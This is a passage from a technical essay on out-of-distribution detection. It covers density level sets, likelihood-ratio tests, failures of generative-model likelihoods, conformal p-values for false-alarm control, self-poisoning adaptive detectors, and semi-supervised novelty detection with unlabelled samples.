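This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ, so the best classifier accepts the level set at ρ. Its risk is the risk from the first section, with outliers distributed according to μ and an outlier share of π = ρ/(1 + ρ). Choosing a density threshold therefore amounts to choosing an outlier distribution and an outlier share. Steinwart and colleagues write that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ".

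For a standard normal ID distribution and outliers uniform on [−10, 10], flagging inputs outside the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has the lowest risk when π is 54%. If the outliers are uniform on [−100, 100], the same rule has the lowest risk when π is 92%. A user who sets α to 5% gets this rule without specifying π or the outliers' range, but it has the lowest risk only for combinations of the two like these.

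The reduction also lets us compare detectors on held-out data, since fresh ID examples and fresh points from μ are enough to estimate the risk. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the lowest possible risk if and only if it converges to the true level set, provided the density equals ρ only on a set of measure zero.

Their result justifies the common practice of training a classifier on artificial outliers, as long as the sampling matches the chosen μ and ρ. But uniform sampling is inefficient in high dimensions. If the ID data fill half the width of a cube in each of 20 dimensions, they occupy about a millionth of its volume. Only about one in a million uniform points would land there, so the classifier would learn little about the edge of the ID region.

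The one-class support vector machine needs no artificial outliers. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, derived it from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The method uses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity such as a Gaussian function of the distance between two inputs. The kernel implicitly maps each input to a point in a space with many more dimensions. There, the method looks for the hyperplane that separates most of the training examples from the origin with the widest margin. It accepts a new input x if

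$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x_i,x) \ge b,$$

where the weights $a_i$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and can't exceed 1/(νn). The user sets ν between 0 and 1. At most a fraction ν of the training examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary, and at least a fraction ν have a positive weight. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, the method rejects at most 50 of them and uses at least 50 to define the boundary.

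When ν = 1, all the weights are equal, and the sum is a standard density estimate that places a small bump on each example. Smaller values of ν shift the weight to examples near the edge of the data. Scott and Nowak report a 2005 proof by Vert and Vert that the method yields a consistent estimate of a density level set. The method therefore relies on the same hidden assumption as the others.

### The best test when the outliers are known

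The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 makes this assumption explicit. Let g be the OOD density. Among all detectors with a false alarm rate of at most α, the lowest miss rate belongs to the one that flags inputs whose likelihood ratio

$$\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the false alarm rate is α. Flagging a small region around x uses up part of the false alarm budget in proportion to f(x) and catches outliers in proportion to g(x). The best detector spends its budget where it catches the most outliers per false alarm.

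If g is a constant c, the ratio is c/f(x), which is highest where the ID density is lowest. Flagging inputs of low density is therefore optimal when outliers are uniform with respect to μ. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) builds on an observation Christopher Bishop made in the 1990s and shows that the density also gives the best possible AUC in this case, because it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

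Ranking inputs by density f(x) is right whenever the likelihood ratio depends only on f(x) and falls as f(x) rises. Uniform outliers meet this condition, but so do some others. For example, if ID inputs are standard normal and outliers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the ratio grows with distance from zero, so flagging both tails is the best test.

Now let the outliers have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so that they crowd around the point where the ID density is highest. The likelihood ratio is

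$$\frac{g(x)}{f(x)} = 10\,e^{-49.5x^2},$$

which is highest at zero. With a false alarm limit of 5%, the low-density detector flags |x| > 1.96. An outlier would have to be 19.6 of its own standard deviations from the mean to trigger it, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵. The best test flags |x| < 0.063 instead. This narrow band also contains 5% of ID inputs, but it catches about 47% of the outliers.

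| Outliers | Caught by flagging \|x\| > 1.96 | Caught by flagging \|x\| < 0.063 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | Practically none | 47% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 33% | 2.5% |
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | 80% | 0.6% |

Both detectors have the same false alarm rate, and we cannot choose between them from ID data alone. The AUC of the density score against the central outliers is 0.06, so reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.94. But we would need information about the outliers to know to reverse it, for example from an unlabelled sample that contains some.

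Uniform outliers are also easy to catch in high dimensions, which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose ID inputs are standard normal in 20 dimensions, and outliers are uniform on a cube that extends from −10 to 10 in each dimension. The low-density detector with a 5% false alarm rate then misses about two outliers in ten trillion. We can infer little from this about how well it catches outliers that resemble ID data.

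### Low density depends on the coordinates

Whether outliers are uniform depends on how one measures the input, even when the measurements contain exactly the same information. Suppose the ID data are the speeds of cars on a test track, uniform between 10 and 100 km/h. The density of speed is the same across this range. If one measures minutes per kilometre instead, the slowest cars have the lowest density, because speeds from 10 to 20 km/h spread over three minutes, while speeds from 90 to 100 km/h fit into 0.07 minutes. A detector that flags the 5% of cars with the lowest density then flags those slower than 14.5 km/h. If one measures kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, the fastest cars have the lowest density, and the detector flags those above 95.5 km/h.

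Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this into an objection to density-based detection. They propose the principle that, given unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, a detector's decisions should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density scores violate it. If z = T(x) is the new coordinate, the density changes by the factor by which T stretches or compresses volume:

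$$f_Z(T(x)) = \frac{f(x)}{|\det T'(x)|}.$$

They prove that stretching a single coordinate can give every input almost any desired density, provided the original density is positive on a convex region and the desired densities are continuous and stay above some positive number. Another transformation makes the density uniform, so no input has a lower density than any other.

The problem remains even when the overall distribution is fixed in advance, as in some generative models, which map images to a standard normal distribution. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that leaves the whole distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of any two chosen points. It rotates a small region, turning the inside more than the edge.

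They also give an example with colours. Nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper gives the share of white as 1001⁻³, but its stated densities require 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the black pixels occupy a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have the same density, and a density detector flags only the grey.

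This objection doesn't apply to the likelihood ratio, because a change of coordinates multiplies f and g by the same factor. Flagging low density is the special case in which g is constant, and which g is constant depends on the coordinates. For example, flagging low density is best against outliers spread evenly over times if the data are in minutes per kilometre, and over energies if they are in kinetic energy. The dependence on coordinates is therefore the same problem as the hidden assumption about outliers. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the assumed outlier distribution openly, although they acknowledge that this requires guessing what the outliers are like.

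Järve and colleagues suggest that some change of coordinates always makes the outliers uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's uniformising transformation, applied to the outlier distribution, does this when the outliers have a positive density on a convex region. But constructing the transformation requires knowing the outlier distribution, and the likelihood ratio would then already be available.

### When image models preferred the wrong images

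Deep generative models learn to produce new examples like their training data. Several kinds also assign a likelihood (a probability or density) to any input, so they can be used for density detection on images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can fail. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images, and models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. For these pairs, flagging inputs with low likelihood did worse than guessing.

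One explanation is that the most probable inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads, but there are so many sequences with about 75 heads that practically every sample is one of them. These sequences make up the typical set, the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average. *Typicality*-based detection therefore flags an input if its log-likelihood is unusually low or high, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the region of high density. On this view, a likelihood test can fail even if the model is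 good.

The typicality test can help when the central outliers are high-dimensional. Suppose ID inputs are standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and outliers have a standard deviation of 0.9 in each dimension. Nearly all outliers then have a higher density than nearly all ID inputs. The squared distance from the centre averages 3,072 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 2,490 for outliers, so the typicality test catches almost all of the outliers. It doesn't help in one dimension because, with a false alarm rate of 5%, it flags |x| > 1.96, just like the density test, and misses the central outliers.

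Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation for the image datasets because it requires CIFAR-10 and house numbers to overlap in a way they find implausible. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing one sequence with 75 heads by the sequence of 100 heads keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability don't justify flagging 100 heads.

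Their own explanation is estimation error, and they show that a tiny error is enough. Suppose there are a million possible ID inputs, all equally likely, and 100 possible outliers. A model that moves slightly more than one ten-thousandth of the probability from the ID inputs to the outliers gives each outlier a higher probability than any ID input. It would generate an outlier only about once in 10,000 draws, and its average negative log-likelihood on ID data would rise from 13.8155 to 13.8156, so the usual measures of a generative model's quality would barely change. Real images may be similar, because there are many more ways to draw a detailed texture than a smooth surface, and house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals.

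Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical that the supports are disjoint, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every image possible under both distributions. Zhang and colleagues answer the coordinate objection by arguing that no invertible transformation can move an outlier into the ID support. The noise argument formally weakens this answer, but not by much in practice. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level (out of 256) and an outlier differs from every ID image by about 20 levels per value, the outlier's exact density would still be vastly lower than that of a typical ID image.

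The evidence on trained models also favours estimation error. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports that detection results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between generative models, which would be surprising if the data alone were the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained one kind of image model to give certain outliers low likelihoods, and its likelihoods for ID images stayed high. So the architecture can represent a model that ranks these outliers below ID images, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. Both explanations can still be right for different outliers, since even a perfect density estimate wouldn't help detect the central outliers in the table.

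### Current generative detectors

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have not made likelihood a reliable score for out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that their exact likelihoods have the same limitations as those of earlier models. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compare detectors on 12 dataset pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, a dataset of faces. The diffusion likelihood has an average AUC of 0.58 across the pairs, and 0.55 on the original problem of telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

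Estimating the density of a classifier's features instead of pixels gives mixed results. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on such features. Its likelihood distinguished CIFAR-10, the ID data, from similar datasets with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the nearest-neighbour score. With ImageNet-200 as ID data, the likelihood's AUC fell to 0.52, while a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.71. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, which would again be estimation error.

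Many newer detectors don't use likelihood. A common method adds noise to an image, lets the diffusion model remove it and flags the image if the result differs too much from the original. This can also fail, because some outliers are easier to restore than ID images. Javid and colleagues illustrate this with ID data on two parallel sheets and outliers halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the model restores it to halfway between them. This is nearly perfect for outliers but wrong for every ID input.

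Their detector, DUO, combines this restoration error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the input. In the two-sheet example, this sensitivity still reveals the model's uncertainty about which sheet is correct, even when the restoration error is misleading. DUO raises the average AUC on the 12 pairs to 0.90, from 0.84 for the best earlier method. But its AUC is only 0.54, little better than chance, when CIFAR-100 is ID and the outliers are faces. DUO sees no real outliers during calibration, but it does need a stand-in for them, because it selects which internal features to use by testing how well they separate ID images from rotated and flipped copies.

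## Can the rate of false alarms be guaranteed without seeing outliers?

A user can control the false alarm rate with ID data alone, but not the miss rate, which also depends on the outliers. The bound for minimum-volume rectangles in the previous section required about 23 million examples because it had to hold for every candidate region at once. If the user chooses the score with one part of the data and the threshold with another, 19 examples in the second part are enough to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

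### Ranking a new input against held-out data

The method uses conformal p-values, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study for outlier detection. It has four steps:

1. Hold out n ID examples as a calibration set and train a score s on the remaining ID data. Lower scores should mean that an input looks more like an outlier.
2. Compute the scores of the calibration examples $X_1,\dots,X_n$.
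3. For a new input x, count how many calibration scores are no higher than its own, and compute
$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s(X_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$
4. Flag x if p(x) ≤ α.

Suppose nine calibration examples have scores of 2.1, 3.0, 3.4, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.5, 6.1 and 7.0. A new input with a score of 2.5 has one calibration score below it, so its p-value is 2/10 = 0.2. An input with a score of 1.8 has none below it, so its p-value is 1/10 = 0.1. That is the lowest possible p-value with nine examples, so nine are too few for a false alarm limit of 5%. With 19 examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, and the detector flags an input only if it scores below all 19.

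The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the new input is ID, reordering it and the calibration examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and ties only raise the p-value, so the probability that p(x) ≤ α is at most α. This bound holds for every ID distribution, in any number of dimensions.

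The calibration data must be held out from training. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures a distance of zero for each of its own training examples. If it were calibrated on those examples, it would flag nearly every new input, because nearly every new input is at a distance greater than zero.

The argument works for any score, including a useless one. Suppose each input's score is a random number drawn independently. A new ID input still has a random rank, so the detector raises false alarms on at most 5% of ID inputs, but it also catches at most 5% of outliers, whatever they are. The same guarantee applies to both scores in the previous section's example with central outliers, where flagging low density caught almost none of the outliers and flagging high density caught 47%.

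The choice of calibration examples also affects how many outliers a detector catches. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, and the scores of ID objects vary with the size of the box. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) therefore groups boxes of similar size, separates those that touch the image border from those that don't, and ranks each box only against ID boxes in its own group. The false alarm limit then holds within each group.

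They illustrate the benefit with equal numbers of small and large boxes. The distance from the ID data is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 10 for small ID boxes and 0 for large ones, and 2 higher for outliers of each size. A single threshold with a 5% false alarm rate flags 10% of small ID boxes and no large ones. It catches 76% of small outliers and no large ones, which is 38% of all outliers. A separate threshold for each size catches 64% of all outliers at the same false alarm rate, and the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.92.

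### One calibration set, many inputs

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a user has only one. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the false alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution,

$$\text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k),\qquad k=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor .$$

With α = 5% and 99 calibration examples, the false alarm rate lies between about 2% and 9% for nine users in ten. With 999 examples, it lies between 3.9% and 6.2%.

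For users who want more certainty, Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most α for every α at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector then flags fewer inputs, so it also misses more outliers.

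Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different test inputs dependent. If the calibration scores are high by chance, all the test inputs look suspicious. The correlation between the p-values of two ID inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over many inputs. Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean batches does so on 20.5% of them. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%. They also derive a correction that restores the 5% rate.

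Another common procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, needs no correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. The user chooses an acceptable rate q. Given the p-values of m test inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this works both for independent p-values and for p-values with a certain kind of positive dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this kind of dependence, so the false discovery rate stays below q on average over calibration sets.

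This is useful when outliers are rare and most alarms would otherwise be false, but it requires a large calibration set. To flag a single outlier among 1,000 inputs at q = 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples.

### Choosing between detectors takes outliers

To control misses as well, the learner needs examples of outliers. In Neyman–Pearson classification, it has samples of both classes and looks for the candidate with the lowest miss rate among those whose false alarm rate is at most α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma solves this problem when both densities are known. The solution does not depend on the outlier share π. When ID inputs were uniform on [0, 2] and outliers on [1, 3], the threshold with the lowest risk depended on π, but with α = 5% the best threshold is 1.9 for every π, although it misses 45% of outliers.

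Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel proposed a rule for samples in 2002. Let $\hat R_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{out}}$ be a candidate's false alarm and miss rates on the training sample. The rule picks

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h\in H} \hat R_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R_{\text{in}}(h)\le \alpha+\tfrac12\varepsilon_{\text{in}}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for minimum-volume sets. If every candidate's sample rates are within $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}/2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}/2$ of its true rates, the chosen detector's true false alarm rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$, and its true miss rate is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ above that of the best candidate within the limit α. For a class with VC dimension V, and with $n_{\text{in}}$ ID examples and $n_{\text{out}}$ outliers, the probability that either bound fails is at most

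$$8\,n_{\text{in}}^{V}e^{-n_{\text{in}}\varepsilon_{\text{in}}^2/128}+8\,n_{\text{out}}^{V}e^{-n_{\text{out}}\varepsilon_{\text{out}}^2/128}.$$

This bound requires the two sample sizes to be fixed in advance. If the examples come from a mixture, the sizes are random, and Cannon and co-authors had only a much looser bound that depends on π. Scott and Nowak (2004), in *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, removed this problem by setting each tolerance from the number of examples that actually turn up:

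$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{128\,\frac{V\ln n_j+\ln(8/\delta_j)}{n_j}},$$

where j stands for "in" or "out" and $\delta_j$ is the allowed probability of failure. For V = 1, equal numbers of both classes, tolerances of 0.2 and 80% confidence, their bound takes 97,104 examples, compared with 2,887,079 for the earlier one. If the class contains only 2¹⁶ candidates, a simpler bound brings the number down to 1,409.

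Both results allow the false alarm rate to exceed α slightly. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) keeps the rate at or below α with probability 1 − δ. The method estimates the two densities, uses their ratio as the score and sets the threshold on separate ID data, with a safety margin. For α = δ = 5%, Tong's formula gives a margin larger than α itself until there are about 52,000 separate ID examples. The beta distribution above allows a less conservative threshold, and it applies to any score trained on other data, including this one. For example, a detector that flags only inputs more suspicious than all of 59 held-out ID examples has a false alarm rate of at most 5% with probability 95%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

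Tong also bounds the misses, but this takes assumptions about the densities. The ID density must stay above a positive number throughout a cube, both densities must be smooth, and the share of ID inputs whose density ratio lies close to the best threshold must be neither too large nor too small. With plenty of ID data and m outliers in d dimensions, the miss rate exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

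$$\Big(\frac{\ln m}{m}\Big)^{\beta(1+\kappa)/(2\beta+d)},$$

where β measures smoothness and κ is larger when fewer ID inputs lie near the threshold. For β = 2 and κ = 1, the exponent is 2/3 in two dimensions and 1/6 in twenty. Halving the excess in twenty dimensions therefore takes at least 64 times as many outliers.

How much outlier data the learner needs also depends on the candidates. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, assume that the ID distribution is known and α is below one half. If the candidates are different thresholds on a single score, each one flags everything that the stricter ones flag. The learner can then take the one that flags the most within the limit, and it needs no outliers at all. (If no candidate flags the most, the excess miss rate still shrinks like 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.)

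Outliers become necessary when each of two candidates flags an input that the other passes, and both pass some third input. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that for a class containing such a pair, under some ID distribution, no learner can guarantee an excess miss rate that shrinks faster than about $\sqrt{V/m}$. This is a worst-case rate, and an easy choice between candidates takes very few outliers. In the example with central outliers, ten outliers would almost certainly show that flagging high density is better, because the chance that this detector misses all ten is only 0.2%.

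### When the normal data change

Exchangeability fails if the distribution of ID inputs changes after calibration. Suppose a detector flags standard normal inputs outside the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and the standard deviation of the ID data then increases to 1.2. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%, with no outliers involved. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) combines a large old sample with a small new one to deal with such shifts. When the old data are misleading, the method performs about as well as it would with the new data alone, but it needs labelled examples of both classes from the new distribution.

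Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested nearest-neighbour scores on 96 combinations of datasets and encoders for images, text and documents. Thresholds calibrated on training data for a false alarm rate of 10% produced a rate of 19.4% on test data, while thresholds calibrated on held-out test data produced 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift, mainly in the variance of the features. For datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose training and test images come from the same source, I suspect much of the gap arises because the features were fitted to the training data, which is the problem that holding out calibration data is meant to avoid.

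### Detectors that update on their own decisions

Some detectors try to adapt to change by learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. One kind keeps a bank of suspected outliers, adds the most suspicious inputs from each batch and scores later inputs partly by their similarity to the bank. If an ID input is added to the bank, similar ID inputs look more suspicious and are more likely to be added too.

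Balachandran models this with the bank's impurity ρ, the share of its entries that are really ID. Suppose that a share a + bρ of new entries is wrong, up to a maximum of 1. The impurity stops changing when new entries are as impure as the bank, so that ρ = a + bρ. Balachandran proves that, if the bank keeps growing, the impurity converges to

$$\rho^*=\min\Big\{\frac{a}{1-b},\,1\Big\}\quad\text{if } b<1,$$

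and to 1 if b ≥ 1, however small a is, as long as it is positive. With a = 0.02, the impurity settles at 4% for b = 0.5 and at 40% for b = 0.95. It reaches 100% at b = 0.98, before b crosses the threshold of 1.

The measured slopes b were between 0.93 and 0.96 in all 96 settings, so none crossed the threshold. The banks still filled with ID inputs because a was about 0.05, which made a/(1 − b) close to 1. When outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, impurity exceeded 90% and the AUC was on average 0.16 lower than for the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, the difference was 0.11. These detectors also flagged almost nothing, so a user who watched only the number of alarms might not notice the failure.

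Feedback is one cause. Another is that the detectors add a fixed fraction of every batch, whether or not it contains outliers. If 1% of inputs are outliers and the detector adds 10% of each batch, at least 90% of the additions are ID, even if its score separates outliers from ID inputs perfectly.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, adds an input to the bank only if its conformal p-value against a fixed set of ID data is very small, about 0.006 or less in the experiments. The bank doesn't affect this test, so wrongly added inputs don't lead to more wrong additions. Impurity stayed at or below 11.1% in all 4,800 standard runs. But at the same false alarm limit, WARDEN caught 11 percentage points fewer outliers (at the median) than a detector that used the original score alone, so the experiments give no reason to keep such a bank.

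### Recalibrating without labels

A user can instead leave the score alone and update only the threshold. Balachandran's method for this, CDC, sets the threshold on a recent window of unlabelled inputs. If the outlier share is at most $\hat\pi$, the detector may flag a share $\alpha(1-\hat\pi)$ of the window, less an allowance for sampling error. Even if every flagged input is ID, the false alarm rate is then at most

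$$\frac{\alpha(1-\hat\pi)}{1-\pi}\le\alpha .$$

With α = 10% and $\hat\pi$ = π = 5%, for example, the detector flags at most 9.5% of all inputs, so even if every flagged input were ID, it would flag at most a tenth of the ID inputs. The guarantee holds whatever the outliers look like, as long as $\hat\pi$ is at least π. The user can set $\hat\pi$ to the largest share of outliers the system should handle. CDC can also estimate π from conformal p-values computed against old ID data, but the estimate is reliable only under a condition that nobody can check without labels.

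Balachandran tested the version with estimated shares in 1,695 runs where π was at most 10% and the old threshold gave a false alarm rate of at least 12%. CDC kept the rate below 10% in every run, and the average was 4.2%. In the median run, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled ID data.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 10% of the old ID data lay beyond the threshold, and that the share beyond it has now risen to 14.5%. The ID data may have drifted, or outliers that look exactly like the most extreme ID inputs may have arrived and now make up 5% of the stream. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, a detector can flag only 10 of the 14.5 percentage points, so in the second case it catches at most 10/14.5 = 69% of the outliers. In general, the limit is

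$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

Outliers that look less like ID data are easier to catch, so the limit doesn't show that 67% was the best possible result in the experiments.

Having people label a random sample of recent inputs removes the ambiguity, and the inputs they confirm as ID can serve as a new calibration set. The sample has to include both inputs the detector passed and inputs it flagged. If people check only the ones it passed, the new calibration set will lack the lowest-scoring ID inputs, and the new threshold will cause too many false alarms.

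## What does an unlabelled sample containing outliers add?

A model in use receives unlabelled inputs, most of them ID and some of them outliers. These inputs provide information about the outliers that ID data alone can't. In an earlier example, the ID data were spread evenly over 100 cells, all the outliers fell in one unknown cell, and π was 0.1. A learner with only ID data could do no better than flag nothing. But among 1,000 unlabelled inputs, about 109 fall in the cell with the outliers and about 9 in each of the others. The learner can use these counts to identify the cell to flag, though it can't tell which of the 109 inputs are outliers.

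### Separating ID data from the mixture

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, turn this idea into a general method. The learner has an ID sample and an unlabelled sample in which a share π of the inputs are outliers. If f is the ID density and g the OOD density, the unlabelled inputs have density (1 − π)f + πg. Dividing by f gives

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f(x)+\pi g(x)}{f(x)} = (1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}.$$

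For any π above zero, the right-hand side rises with the likelihood ratio g/f. Ranking inputs by the left-hand ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by g/f, which gives the best detector at every false alarm limit α. The learner can estimate the left-hand ratio by training an ordinary classifier to tell ID examples from unlabelled ones. It doesn't need labelled outliers, the value of π or any assumption about where the outliers are. The learner can also find the central outliers that a low-density detector missed, because at π = 0.1 about 9% of unlabelled inputs fall in the narrow band that holds 5% of ID data.

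The same argument works without densities. A detector with false alarm rate $R_{\text{in}}$ and miss rate $R_{\text{out}}$ passes a share

$$(1-\pi)(1-R_{\text{in}})+\pi R_{\text{out}}$$

of the unlabelled inputs. Among detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one that passes the fewest unlabelled inputs also misses the fewest outliers, and counting the inputs it passes takes no labels.

This leads to the Neyman–Pearson rule from the previous section, with the unlabelled sample in place of labelled outliers. For a class with VC dimension V, $n_{\text{in}}$ ID examples and $n_{\text{mix}}$ unlabelled inputs, Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

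$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat h)\le \alpha+c\,\varepsilon(n_{\text{in}}),\qquad R_{\text{out}}(\hat h)-R_{\text{out}}(h^*)\le \frac{c}{\pi}\big(\varepsilon(n_{\text{in}})+\varepsilon(n_{\text{mix}})\big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \varepsilon(n)=\sqrt{\frac{V\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here c is a constant and h* is the best candidate within the false alarm limit. The paper puts the size of the unlabelled sample in the first bound. This must be a slip, because the rule measures false alarms on ID examples. The theorem assumes that the best candidate's false alarm rate equals the limit, which allowing random choices between candidates can ensure.

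If the class of candidates grows suitably with the data, the detector approaches the best possible one for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which concern learners that see only ID data.

### The cost of rare outliers

The second bound includes the factor 1/π because a few outliers change the unlabelled sample very little. Suppose two detectors have the same false alarm rate, but one misses 10 percentage points more outliers. At π = 0.5, that detector passes 5 points more of the unlabelled inputs. At π = 0.01, it passes only 0.1 points more, so an estimation error of 0.1 points is enough to hide the difference. The bound therefore multiplies the estimation error by 100 at π = 0.01. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so cancelling this factor takes about 10,000 times as much data, both ID and unlabelled.

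A sample of n unlabelled inputs contains about πn outliers. If someone labelled them, the error in the miss rate would be of order 1/√(πn). At π = 0.01 that is 10/√n, ten times smaller than the 100/√n we get when we don't know which inputs are the outliers.

Rarity does less harm to estimates of precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers. Blanchard and colleagues' bound for precision divides the estimation error by the share of inputs that the best detector flags, rather than by π. With α = 5%, dividing by that share multiplies the error by at most about 20, however rare the outliers are.

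### When the sample contains no outliers

If π is zero, the two samples come from the same distribution, and a classifier trained to separate them can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that adds some artificial, uniformly distributed points to the unlabelled sample. If that sample has no real outliers, the classifier learns to separate ID data from the uniform points, so it flags points where ID data has low density. When there are real outliers, the artificial points should be too few to affect the classifier much.

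The number of artificial points to add is a compromise. If they make up a share p of the modified sample, the bound on excess misses contains the term p/(π(1 − p)). At π = 0.01, one artificial point in a thousand adds about 10 percentage points to the bound. But when π is zero, the corresponding bound has a factor 1/p, so a very small p makes learning slow.

They compared the methods on 18 classification datasets, treating one class as ID and drawing outliers from the other. All the methods used kernel density estimates, which place a small bump on each example. The table gives the AUC averaged over the datasets. The hybrid in the table adds half as many artificial points as there are unlabelled inputs.

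| Method | π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag low ID density | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Separate ID from unlabelled data | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Hybrid | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The unlabelled samples were small, and at π = 0.1 the smallest contained fewer than ten outliers, which helps explain why the advantage disappears so early. The results behind the averages also differed widely between datasets. On the ionosphere dataset, the low-density detector had an AUC of 0.26, far worse than chance. Using the unlabelled data raised it to 0.93 at π = 0.5 and to 0.62 at π = 0.1.

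### How many outliers are there?

The unlabelled sample also says something about π. Since a share 1 − π of it is ID, any detector must pass at least 1 − π times as large a share of unlabelled inputs as of ID inputs. Rearranging gives

$$\pi \ge 1-\frac{\text{share of unlabelled inputs passed}}{\text{share of ID inputs passed}}.$$

For example, suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 2], outliers are uniform on [1, 3], and a detector passes only inputs below 1. It passes half of the ID inputs. If it passes 45% of the unlabelled inputs, π is at least 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 10%. The bound is exact here because no outliers lie below 1. With finite samples, Blanchard and colleagues subtract a margin for estimation error. If the bound is still positive, the user can conclude that the unlabelled sample differs from the ID data.

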